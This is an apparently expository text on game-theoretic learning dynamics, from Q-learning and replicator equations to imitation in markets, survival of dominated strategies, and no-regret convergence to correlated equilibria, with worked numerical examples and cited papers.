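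The limit holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time, but over longer periods a learner with a fixed step size can end up somewhere else. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies always mixes evenly. Heads and tails then earn the same on average, so the replicator dynamics leave the learner's policy unchanged. A Cross learner still takes a random step after every win. Once its policy is to always show heads, it never tries tails again, and the same holds for always showing tails. Its policy therefore drifts at random and, given unlimited time, approaches one of these two policies with probability 1. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* shows that the approximation stays good for any length of time near a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching.

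### Q-learning and the effect of exploration

Cross's rule changes the probabilities directly. Q-learning instead keeps an estimate Q(i) of what each action is worth, and after each round it moves the chosen action's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward. Under Boltzmann exploration, the learner then picks actions with probabilities

π(i) = exp(Q(i)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(j)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how much the learner explores. If the learner estimates that one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, it picks that action 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 99.995% of the time when τ is 0.1.

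Suppose for now that the learner updates all its estimates at once, so that each Q(i) changes at the rate α[Eᵢ − Q(i)]. The formula for π(i) implies that Q(i) equals τ log π(i) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Differentiating the formula and substituting for Q gives

dπ(i)/dt = (α/τ)π(i)[Eᵢ − Σ π(j)Eⱼ] − απ(i)[log π(i) − Σ π(j) log π(j)].

The payoff term is the replicator dynamics again, and researchers call it selection. The logarithmic term, called exploration, shifts probability from common actions to rare ones, regardless of their payoffs.

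A mixed policy stops changing when selection and exploration cancel, which happens when

π(i) = exp(Eᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Eⱼ/τ).

If this holds for every player at once, the policies form a quantal response equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) takes the general definition from McKelvey and Palfrey's work of 1995. The definition requires that each player's probabilities vary continuously with the expected payoffs, that better actions are more likely, and that every action has some chance of being chosen. The model of human mistakes at the end of the previous section is the exponential version of this equilibrium.

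At the quantal response equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs, each player cooperates 23% of the time if τ is 1, 10% if τ is 0.5, and less than 0.01% if τ is 0.1. As τ falls and the players explore less, play approaches the Nash equilibrium.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that with two players, two actions each and any positive amount of exploration, solutions of the equation always converge to a rest point. Which rest point they reach can change abruptly with the temperature. In the stag hunt, with the same payoffs as in the opening section, solving the rest-point equation at τ = 0.3 gives one stable point where each player hunts the stag 94% of the time and another where each does so 0.1% of the time. Above a temperature of about 0.32, the first point no longer exists, so two learners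 who hunt the stag together at 0.3 will drift to hunting hare if the temperature rises to 0.35. They will not return to the stag if it falls back to 0.3, because hunting hare is also stable at that temperature.

All of this assumed that the learner updates every estimate at once. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it took, so an action with a probability of 1% gets an update about once in a hundred rounds, and its estimate can go out of date as the opponent changes. The discount factor also matters, because Q-learning normally adds the discounted value of the best action to each reward. The policy depends only on differences between estimates, so this addition would cancel if every estimate received it, but it doesn't cancel when only one does.

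In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard equation predicts that learners settle at the quantal response equilibrium. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show that actual Q-learners could instead cooperate for long periods that looked stable but eventually ended. With a high discount factor, they could also oscillate without settling.

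The equation and the algorithm can be brought into closer agreement by changing either one. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning changes the algorithm by dividing each step by the probability of the chosen action, so that rare actions get bigger steps. Another option is to update the algorithm only after large batches of rounds. According to Goll and colleagues, the standard equation fits well for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) instead changes the equation to account for the probability that an action comes up at least once in a batch. For an action with a probability of 1%, that is about 10% in a batch of 10 rounds and 63% in a batch of 100.

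### Cycles and chaos

Without exploration, the replicator dynamics may never settle. For example, suppose two learners play rock-paper-scissors, earning 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and both start by choosing rock 40% of the time, paper 35% and scissors 25%. Paper earns 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 on average, while rock earns −0.10 and scissors −0.05. Both learners therefore play paper more often, which makes scissors more profitable. As scissors then becomes more common, rock becomes more profitable.

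The policies move in a closed loop. If R, P and S are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the payoffs of the three actions are S − P, R − S and P − R, which add up to zero. The average payoff is also zero, because the two learners have the same policy. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the average, so the sum of the three logarithms stays constant. The product R × P × S therefore keeps its starting value of 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.035. At the equilibrium it would be 1/27, or about 0.037, so the learners never reach it. Garrido-Merchán simulated this path for 50,000 small steps, after which the product was 0.034995 and the probability of rock was 0.419.

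On this loop each probability swings between about 25% and 43%, while both learners earn exactly zero on average at every moment. A plot of their rewards would therefore look the same as at equilibrium. The Nash gap would differ, because an opponent who knew the current policy could win between 0.08 and 0.16 per round, depending on the point in the loop.

The average policy over a full loop is much better than any single policy along it. Each probability returns to where it started, so each action's payoff must average zero over the loop. This can happen only if the average policy uses all three actions equally, which is the equilibrium. Similarly, in the imitation games, the mixture over rounds matched the expert but the latest policy did not.

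In other games the path never repeats. Sato and colleagues derived coupled replicator equations for groups of reinforcement learners and applied them to versions of rock-paper-scissors. They found stable cycles, but also deterministic chaos, in which two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. Nobody can predict the learners' policies far ahead in the chaotic case, even with the exact equations, because any error in measuring their starting point grows.

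*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) cites evidence that chaos becomes more common as the number of players grows. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023), where players interact only with their neighbours in a network, the effect of adding players depended on how the network was connected. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the amount of exploration needed for stability was the same however many players there were. When everyone was connected to everyone, the amount needed depended on the number of players, and cycles and chaos were common even in small groups. In simulations with 15 agents, *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) found that learners that explored little kept cycling, while those that explored enough came to rest.

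### Looking one step ahead

Many learners adjust their policies by gradient steps, as the policy and the discriminator in GAIL do. A game with two numbers shows why this can fail. Player 1 chooses x and earns xy, and player 2 chooses y and earns −xy. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. Player 1's payoff rises at the rate y as x increases, and player 2's rises at the rate −x as y increases. If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

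x + 0.1y and y − 0.1x.

From (1, 1), this leads to (1.1, 0.9), and the distance from the equilibrium grows from 1.4142 to 1.4213. Squaring and adding the two new values shows that every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + 0.1²), or 1.00499. After 200 steps, the distance is 1.414 × 1.00499²⁰⁰, or about 3.83.

The distance from the equilibrium grows because the joint step is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point. Each step therefore follows a tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With steps of 0.01, the players need 2,000 steps to go as far around the equilibrium, and the distance still grows to 1.56. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle forever, much like the learners in rock-paper-scissors.

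In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, both players take a trial step, measure the gradients there, and apply those gradients from their original position. In the example, the trial step leads to (1.1, 0.9), where the gradients are 0.9 and −1.1. The actual step from (1, 1) then leads to (1.09, 0.89), which is 1.4072 from the origin. Each step multiplies the distance by √(0.99² + 0.1²), or 0.99504, so after 200 steps it is about 0.52. Player 1 raises x less than it would with an ordinary gradient step because player 2 is about to lower y, and this small difference makes the players spiral inward instead of outward.

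Looking ahead takes two gradient measurements per step. Optimistic methods need only one because they reuse the previous gradient. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2025) traces these methods back to work by Popov in 1980. The player assumes that the gradient will change again as it just did, so it uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In this game, 200 optimistic steps of size 0.1 also bring the distance down to about 0.52. The optimistic multiplicative weights that Chen, Zhou and colleagues analysed for preference games apply the same idea.

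Regularisation pulls each player towards a reference point. If player 1 pays a penalty of 0.05x² and player 2 one of 0.05y², each ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by 0.99504, the same factor as with look-ahead. The reference point here is (0, 0), which is also the equilibrium. If the penalties instead pull the players towards (1, 1), they come to rest at about (0.109, −0.089), close to the equilibrium but not at it. Exploration shifts the resting point of Q-learners in the same way, which is why they stop at a quantal response equilibrium.

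The players can remove this error by moving the reference point. If they restart with (0.109, −0.089) as the new reference, the next resting place is about ten times closer to the equilibrium, and repeating this brings them arbitrarily close. DeepNash, a program that learned to play the board game Stratego, moves its reference in this way.

### When learners see only their own payoffs

The gradient steps above require each player to know how every possible change would affect its payoff. Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action it took. No-regret rules can still shrink the average policy's gap in zero-sum games, in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Last-iterate convergence, in which the policies being played converge and not just their average, is harder to achieve.

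Fiegel and colleagues proved this with a small game in which one player tries to avoid losing. The table shows the probability that the row player loses.

| | Column left | Column right |
|---|---|---|
| Row up | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row down | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium policy is an even mixture for every ε, but the row player's depends on ε. The row player should play up 59% of the time if ε is 0.05 and 43% of the time if ε is −0.05. But if the column player mixes evenly, up and down both lose half the time whatever ε is, so the row player cannot learn which game it is in. The row player can learn less about its own equilibrium policy as the column player gets closer to an even mixture. If the column player chooses left 60% of the time, the chance of losing with up differs by 0.02 between the two games. At 51% the difference is 0.002, which takes about a hundred times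 as many rounds to detect.

When neither player sees the other's actions, the gap of the current policies after t rounds cannot shrink faster than 1/t^(1/3) on average, or than 1/t^(1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at a rate of 1/√t, a million at 1/t^(1/3) and 100 million at 1/t^(1/4). *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) achieves the 1/t^(1/4) rate at every round without fixing the number of rounds in advance. It uses a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, so the learners keep trying every action. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same rate for continuous choices such as prices, but its learners observe the average payoff of a mixed policy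 rather than the payoff of one random draw.

If the row player sees the opponent's actions, it can keep separate records for left and right and estimate ε even if the column player mixes evenly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to restore the 1/√t rate. This is still hard because judging a good pair of policies can require data on pairs that include bad actions, which the learners should rarely play. In experiments on security games, the paper's algorithm converged faster than methods that ignored the opponent's actions.

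*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces how much having many actions slows convergence. Its algorithm builds on a technique from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), in which each learner runs an ordinary no-regret rule internally but plays the average of the policies that the rule has produced. The rule requires the payoffs of the learner's actions against the opponent's latest internal policy, but the learner only ever faces the opponent's average. If the learner can see the payoffs of all its actions against that average, it can recover the required payoffs by subtraction. For example, if an action earns 0.20 against the average of ten policies and 0.18 against the average of the first nine, it must earn 10 × 0.20 − 9 × 0.18 = 0.38 against the tenth. Under bandit feedback, the two averages are only estimates,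 and an error of 0.01 in each could shift the result by 0.19. Zhang limits such errors by giving less weight to internal policies that differ a lot from the policy in play.

The table compares the bounds for d actions per player, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Here the gap is the sum of both players' possible gains, with payoffs between −1 and 1. Zhang worked out how the first bound depends on d.

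| Result | Sees the opponent's action | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegel and colleagues (2026) | No | d²/t^(1/4) | 10¹⁶ |
| Hait and colleagues | Yes | d²/√t | 10⁸ |
| Zhang | Yes | √(d/t) | 10⁵ |

No algorithm can improve on Zhang's rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, but the constants matter in practice. With ten actions and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in Zhang's proof make the algorithm play at least 48 million rounds before it first halves its guaranteed gap, from 2 to 1. The theory describes how the difficulty grows, but an engineer would have to choose much more aggressive settings and test them.

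In self-play on one computer, the program can avoid the slower rates by recording both players' actions. These rates matter more for separate learners, such as bidders who see only whether they won. Outside zero-sum games, guarantees of convergence to a Nash equilibrium are much rarer.

### What a reward curve hides

Engineers usually follow training by plotting reward. A curve that rises and then flattens is reasonable evidence that a single learner in a fixed environment has finished learning, but it can be misleading when learners play each other. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 on rock-paper-scissors, starting both players near the equilibrium. After 2,000 steps, one player's probability of rock had fallen from 40% to 14%, and the players' total divergence from the equilibrium had risen from 0.036 to 1.20. The total would be 2.20 if each player always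 showed one sign. The players' win rate against each other can stay roughly flat during such a run because their policies change together.

Fictitious play, in which each player best responds to how often the other has made each move so far, is a more extreme case. In Garrido-Merchán's run on matching pennies, both players had shown heads 50.25% of the time after 20,000 rounds, very close to the equilibrium of 50%. But each player chose every move deterministically, so an opponent who knew the rule could have won every round. The latest policy from this run was therefore very poor, although the average policy was nearly optimal.

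The Nash gap, or exploitability, detects both problems because it tests each policy against the best possible reply to it rather than against the current opponent. To measure it, an engineer can freeze one policy and train a new agent against it. In rock-paper-scissors, finding the best reply only requires comparing the expected payoffs of three moves. In a large game, the new agent may not find the best reply, so its winnings are only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. A large measured gap therefore proves that a policy is weak, but a small one may only mean that the new agent did not train for long enough.

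## Populations whose members copy one another

A learner that imitates an expert copies the expert's behaviour without considering how much reward it earned. A population of learners doesn't need an expert, because each member can observe what another member did and how much reward it earned, and copy those that did better. The copier needs no recorded demonstrations, and it doesn't need to know the rules of the game or the full list of actions. But the members it copies are also learners, and they may have done well through luck or at the copier's expense.

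### Copying in proportion to the payoff gap

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for the best way to copy when members know very little. In each round, every member picks an action, receives an uncertain payoff between 0 and a known maximum M, and then sees the action and payoff of one other member drawn at random. Members remember nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag recommends a rule called proportional imitation, under which a member copies only someone who earned more, with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by M.

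Let xᵢ be the share of members who use action i, and Fᵢ the action's average payoff. When a user of i and a user of j observe each other, the chance that the second copies the first, minus the chance that the first copies the second, is the difference between their payoffs divided by M. On average this is (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/M. Action i therefore gains xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/M from action j per round, or loses that amount if the expression is negative. The shares add up to 1, so summing over all j gives

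change in xᵢ = xᵢ[Fᵢ − Σ xⱼFⱼ]/M.

This is the replicator dynamics in discrete steps, the same equation that the previous section derived from one learner's reinforcement. If half of a large population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and members meet at random, one round with M = 5 raises the share of defectors from 50% to 57.5%. Schlag proved that a large enough population stays close to the path given by this equation for any fixed number of rounds.

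Schlag required that a rule never lower a member's expected payoff, whatever payoffs the actions yield and however many members use each action. He proved that under any such rule, members switch only to actions they have just seen, and the net flow between two actions is proportional to the difference in their payoffs. But the requirement treats the other members' actions as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each switch to defection raises the switcher's payoff if the others' actions stay the same, but as defection spreads from half the population to nearly all of it, the average payoff falls from 2.25 to nearly 1.

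### Rules that ignore the size of the gap

Copying anyone who earned more can lead a population to the worse action. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, for an average of 4. A member who used the risky action and meets a safe one switches whenever the gamble failed, which is 60% of the time. A safe member who meets a risky one switches only when the gamble succeeded, which is 40% of the time. The population therefore drifts toward the safe action, and Schlag showed that in a very large population everyone ends up using it.

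Proportional imitation corrects this because a failed gamble pays only 3 less than the safe action, while a successful one pays 7 more. Risky members now switch with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and safe members with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The better action has a net gain of 0.10, the difference between the average payoffs divided by 10.

A rule based on dissatisfaction moves the shares by the same amount on average as proportional imitation, but individuals change their actions far more often. If members switch with probability (10 − own payoff)/10 and ignore what the other member earned, risky members switch 60% of the time and safe members 70%.

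*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies populations whose members play games with one another and copy anyone who earned more. In one example, the first strategy pays 10 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second always pays 3. If 40% of the population uses the first strategy, it averages 4 and would spread under proportional imitation. Under Loginov's rule, however, the 60% of its users who met the second strategy earned 0 and will copy anyone who earned 3, while only the 40% who earned 10 will attract imitators. The first strategy therefore dies out, and everyone earns 3 instead of 10. To spread, it needs an initial share above 50% under this rule, compared with 30% under proportional imitation.

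Under other rules, the probability of copying is a smooth but nonlinear function of the payoff difference, such as the S-shaped Fermi function. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that these rules do not lead to the replicator equation either.

### Copying a rival

In a market, the member who did better may be a direct competitor. Suppose two firms each choose an output, the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. A firm's best response to a rival output of q is (12 − q)/2. If both firms best-respond, they settle at 4 units each, where the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is the Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot outcome. If the firms colluded, they would each produce 3 units and earn 18.

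Now suppose that each firm copies whichever of the two earned more in the last period, and occasionally tries something else. Both sell at the same price, so the firm with the larger output earns more as long as the price is above zero. The table shows two experiments, each of which the rival then copies.

| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 |
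| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

When a firm first experiments by raising its output from 4 units to 5, its profit falls by 1 and its rival's falls by 4. A firm that compared its profit with what it earned before would go back to 4, but a firm that only compares its profit with its rival's stays at 5, and the rival copies it. Once both produce 6 units, a firm that cuts its output to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so it returns to 6. If it tries 7, the price stays at zero and the two firms earn the same, but with even a tiny cost per unit the larger producer would lose more.

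Vega Redondo (1996) proved in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* that when firms copy success and rarely experiment, the only long-run outcome is the one economists call Walrasian. Each firm produces the quantity that would maximise its profit if it took the price as given, which here drives the price down to the cost of production.

Schlag's rule instead leads to the Cournot outcome in such markets. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003) showed in *Imitation* that the two models differ mainly because of whom the firms observe, and much less because of how they copy. Suppose there are many separate markets with two firms each, and each firm sees only its counterparts in the other markets. If every firm produces 4 and one tries 5, that firm earns 15 while its counterparts earn 16, so nobody copies it.

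Memory also changes the result. A firm that remembers the previous period knows that 4 units earned 16, so the 15 it earned from 5 units no longer looks like a success. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, proved that with at least one period of memory, every output from the Cournot to the Walrasian level (here 4 to 6 units) is a long-run outcome. Bergin and Bernhardt found that when firms compare average profits over a long enough memory, copying leads to the cooperative outcome, here 3 units each, so firms could behave like a cartel without intending to.

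Vega Redondo's result also depends on the firms being exactly alike. Suppose one of two firms gets a fixed bonus of 1 per period, and outputs change in steps of 0.05. Both firms start at 4 units, and the firm with the bonus cuts its output to 3.95. The price rises to 4.05, and that firm earns 17.00 with its bonus, against the rival's 16.20. The rival copies the cut, although the first firm is ahead only because of its bonus. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that with any such advantage and small enough steps, every state in which all firms produce the same amount keeps recurring in the long run.

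Firms may also copy each other's way of deciding. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) analyses a model in which firms may adopt a rule that another firm already uses if its average past profit is high. Best responding can spread in this model, even though a copier can earn more than a best responder it competes with. Suppose two copiers have each produced 6 units and earned nothing for 20 periods, and one of them switches to best responding. In the next period it cuts its output to 3 units and earns 9. The other stays at 6 and earns 18, but its average over 21 periods is only 0.86, so it may switch too, and the two then move to 4 units each. If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about outputs, both best responders at the Cournot output and copiers at the Walrasian output can last in the long run.

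### How people copy in the laboratory

The 2003 paper by Apesteguia and colleagues also tested how much it matters whom people observe. Its 162 subjects played 60 rounds of a market game in groups of three, choosing outputs between 20 and 40. The colluding output was 20, the Cournot output 30 and the Walrasian output 40. Subjects did not know the payoff function, and the computer formed new groups every round. Some subjects saw the choices and payoffs of the rivals in their group, some saw those of players in the same role in other groups, and some saw both. Simulated players copied the most successful choice 80% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

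| What subjects saw | Long-run prediction | Simulated average output | Subjects' average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 40 | 37.7 | 33.0 |
| Same role elsewhere | 30 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Both | 30, 36 or 40 | 33.6 | 31.7 |

The order of the averages matches the theory, and the differences are statistically significant, but subjects who saw their rivals stayed well below 40. Subjects followed the rule of copying the best in 48% to 59% of their decisions, depending on what they saw, compared with 35% for simulated players who chose at random. About a tenth of the subjects followed it more than 80% of the time. When subjects changed their action, they were more likely to choose the most successful one if it had done much better than their own, as Schlag's rule implies.

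Subjects copied rivals more readily than people in the same role elsewhere, although those people were better guides to what would pay. One possible reason is that people dislike being behind a direct competitor. The 2008 experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues gives this some support. It had 15 groups of three, and in eight of them one player got a hidden bonus. Simulated copiers earned at least 35% more when one of them had a bonus. The bonus made no significant difference among the subjects, whose average output was 34.7 with it and 34.1 without it. Their most common choice was 40 in both cases. A player who wants to beat the others by as much as possible would behave this way, because a fixed bonus doesn't change which output gives the biggest lead. The experiment cannot separate this motive from copying.

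These subjects could depart from any copying rule, but programs that copy one another follow the rule their designers wrote, so they could behave more like the simulations than like the subjects.

### Strategies that nobody uses

Pure copying cannot introduce a new strategy. In the replicator equation, a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. If everyone in the prisoner's dilemma population cooperates, everyone keeps cooperating, although a single defector would earn 5 instead of 3.

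A small population can also lose a good strategy. Suppose one member uses the risky action from the earlier example and everyone else uses the safe one. With probability 0.6 the gamble fails, so nobody copies it, and its user then switches to the safe action with probability 0.3. In each round that starts this way, the population has an 18% chance of permanently losing the better action.

Letting members sometimes try actions they have not seen could remedy this, but no rule that does so can meet Schlag's criterion. An unseen action might be the worst one available, and trying it would then lower the member's expected payoff. Trying unseen actions also weakens another guarantee, about strategies that no rational player would use.

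### When dominated strategies survive

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the population does. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating one's shrinks at a proportional rate equal to the payoff gap. If the gap is always at least 0.1, the ratio falls by at least 63% every 10 units of time, so the dominated strategy dies out. *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) traces this extinction result to work by Akin in 1980 and Nachbar in 1990. The dominated strategy dies out under every copying rule in which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher proportional growth rates, provided every strategy has some users at the start.

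A mixture of strategies can also dominate a strategy. Suppose one strategy yields 4 wherever another yields 1, and 1 wherever the other yields 4. Choosing between them by coin toss yields 2.5 on average, more than a third strategy that always yields 2. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified a condition, convex monotonicity, that also guarantees the elimination of strategies dominated by a mixture, and showed that without it some of them survive in some games. Copying anyone who earned more does not guarantee their elimination. Loginov proved that this rule eliminates strategies that a single other strategy strictly dominates. But the rule depends only on which payoffs are higher, so it works the same way whether the third strategy always yields 2 or always yields 3, since both lie between 1 and 4. In his example, the third strategy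 can survive.

*Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) studies members who can adopt strategies that nobody uses. Under one such rule, a member picks a strategy at random from the full list and switches with a probability proportional to its payoff advantage. The paper's first example starts from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser loses more than the winner gains, so play under this rule keeps cycling. The example then adds a twin of scissors with identical payoffs. Members who consider switching are equally likely to pick scissors or its twin from the list, so both gain the same number of new users. If scissors has a share of 30% and the twin 10%, a gain of one percentage point for each increases scissors by about 3% and the twin by 10%. The two shares therefore become equal over time.

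The last step is to lower the twin's payoff slightly, so that scissors strictly dominates it. The advantage of being rare offsets the lower payoff, so the twin's share rises above one sixth infinitely often. This requires that play never settle, because if it did, payoffs would stop changing and members would leave the twin for good.

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that, under any rule that meets four mild conditions, dominated strategies survive in some games. The strategies' shares of the population must respond continuously to payoffs, strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow, play may come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, and an unused strategy must appear if it is a best response. Members who nearly always copy but occasionally pick from the full list of strategies can satisfy all four, so even a little exploration can remove the guarantee that dominated strategies die out.

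Mertikopoulos and Viossat showed that pure copying can have the same effect if members do not choose whom to copy uniformly at random. In their simplest example, a member who meets someone with its own strategy tries once more to meet someone different. It then adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to what that strategy earns. Suppose strategy A always pays 10 and strategy B always pays 8. If x is B's share, the flows from A to B and from B to A balance when

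8 × (2 − x) = 10 × (1 + x),

which gives x = 1/3. A third of the population goes on using a strategy that is worse in every circumstance. Users of the common strategy often meet their own kind and look again, which gives the rare strategy extra chances. With this rule, B survives whenever it pays more than half as much as A.

A rule that favours common strategies can be worse. Suppose each member meets three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and again adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. If A has a payoff of 10, B has a payoff of 9 and 60% of the population starts with B, a member finds B in the majority 65% of the time. B then spreads until everyone uses it.

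In both examples, members can switch to a strategy that earns less than their own. Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that dominated strategies can survive even if members switch only to strategies that currently earn more, although this requires at least three strategies and play that keeps cycling. Users of the dominating strategy then never switch directly to the dominated one, but users of other strategies keep adopting it when it earns more than theirs. In games built for the proof, if the payoff gap between the two strategies is small enough, the dominated strategy keeps a share of nearly half under a rule that favours rare strategies. With the same small gap, it keeps nearly 100% under a rule that favours common strategies if it starts out more common than the dominating strategy.

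## What learning rules can and cannot converge to

Populations of agents that copy one another can keep using a dominated strategy, partly because each agent compares only the strategies it happens to see. In the long run, a learner with vanishing regret does as well on average as any fixed action, including those it never used. Whether this prevents it from playing dominated strategies depends on what low regret implies about joint play.

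### From vanishing regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose several learners play a matrix game for T rounds. Let σ be the record of their joint play, which gives each joint action the share of rounds in which it occurred. Write uᵢ(a) for player i's payoff from joint action a, and uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) for its payoff if it plays b while the others keep to a. Player i's average regret is

max over b of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)], with a the joint action of round t.

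Averaging over rounds is the same as averaging over σ, so the average regret equals

max over b of E_σ[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] − E_σ[uᵢ(a)].

Player i's average regret is the most that player could gain under σ, the empirical distribution of joint play, by committing in advance to one fixed action. As every player's average regret approaches zero, σ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, although it may never converge to a single equilibrium in that set.

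The set can contain very poor play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each chooses left, right or stop.

| | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Stop | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Going left strictly dominates stopping, because stopping always gives a payoff of −1 and going left never gives less than 0. Suppose that over 300 rounds both drivers go left 100 times, both go right 100 times and both stop 100 times. Each driver's total payoff is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. Always going left or always going right would also have given 100, so both drivers have zero regret. Their record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though they take a strictly dominated action a third of the time. If stopping gave −0.1 instead, that share could rise to five sixths.

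Some no-regret learners would produce this record. For example, a driver could cycle through left, right and stop as long as the other does the same, and switch to multiplicative weights once the other deviates. Its average regret would vanish against any opponent. A driver that used multiplicative weights from the start would soon give up stopping, because with each round the total payoff of stopping falls further behind that of going left. Some no-regret rules therefore achieve more than the guarantee requires.

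The record is also a joint distribution, and separate policies may be unable to reproduce it. If an engineer deploys each driver's average policy separately, each driver independently picks each of the three actions a third of the time. They then average −0.11, and either could gain 0.44 by always going left. Reproducing the equilibrium requires a random signal that both policies can read while they run.

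Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much more a learner would have earned by applying the best replacement rule to its past actions, where the rule may give each action its own substitute. For example, the rule "go left wherever I stopped, and change nothing else" would have earned each driver 100 more, so the drivers have swap regret but no ordinary regret.

When every player's average swap regret vanishes, the same calculation shows that the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. These are distributions from which no player gains by deviating, even after seeing its recommended action, and they never include a strictly dominated action. The signal in the opening section's game of chicken produces a correlated equilibrium. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve expects the other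 to swerve two times in three, and averages 4.67 either way. Garrido-Merchán shows that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide in every game with two players and two actions each, so the difference does not appear in textbook games of that size.

Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the rule for each action, and each copy outputs probabilities for what to play in place of that action. The learner then plays the probabilities that stay the same after all these replacements. For example, if the copy for stopping has low regret, then playing some other fixed action every time the learner stopped would not have helped much.

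### Impossibility results for Nash equilibrium

In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a large class of uncoupled learning rules reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. Garrido-Merchán describes this class as rules under which strategies change smoothly, continuously and without randomness, and the direction in which each player's strategy changes depends only on the current strategies and that player's own payoffs. The theorem holds even when restricted to games with only one equilibrium.

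Matching pennies illustrates the reason. Let p and q be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. The row player is indifferent when q = 1/2, whatever p is. The equilibrium value of p depends on the column player's payoffs: it is 1/2 in the standard game, but 1/3 if the column player wins 3 instead of 1 for showing tails against heads. The row player's rule cannot depend on those payoffs, so at q = 1/2 it must stand still for every p that could be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Close to the equilibrium of the standard game, the motion is therefore approximately

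dp/dt = A(q − 1/2) and dq/dt = B(p − 1/2)

for some constants A and B. If A and B have opposite signs, the solutions of these equations circle the equilibrium, and if they have the same sign, almost all solutions move away. Neither case gives the steady exponential approach that the theorem's definition of convergence requires.

Rules with memory or randomness can fall outside the 2003 theorem. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled rule that reaches a pure equilibrium, one without randomisation, with probability 1 in every game that has one. A player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response, and otherwise picks at random. This is a blind search. With two players, ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, random choices land on the equilibrium twice in a row about once in 10,000 rounds. One round of memory is not enough to guarantee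 convergence to a pure equilibrium, and no uncoupled rule with finite memory makes the players' probabilities converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. But failures can be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that with enough players, a simple rule finds a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Bayesian learners, which use the whole history, also fall outside the 2003 theorem.

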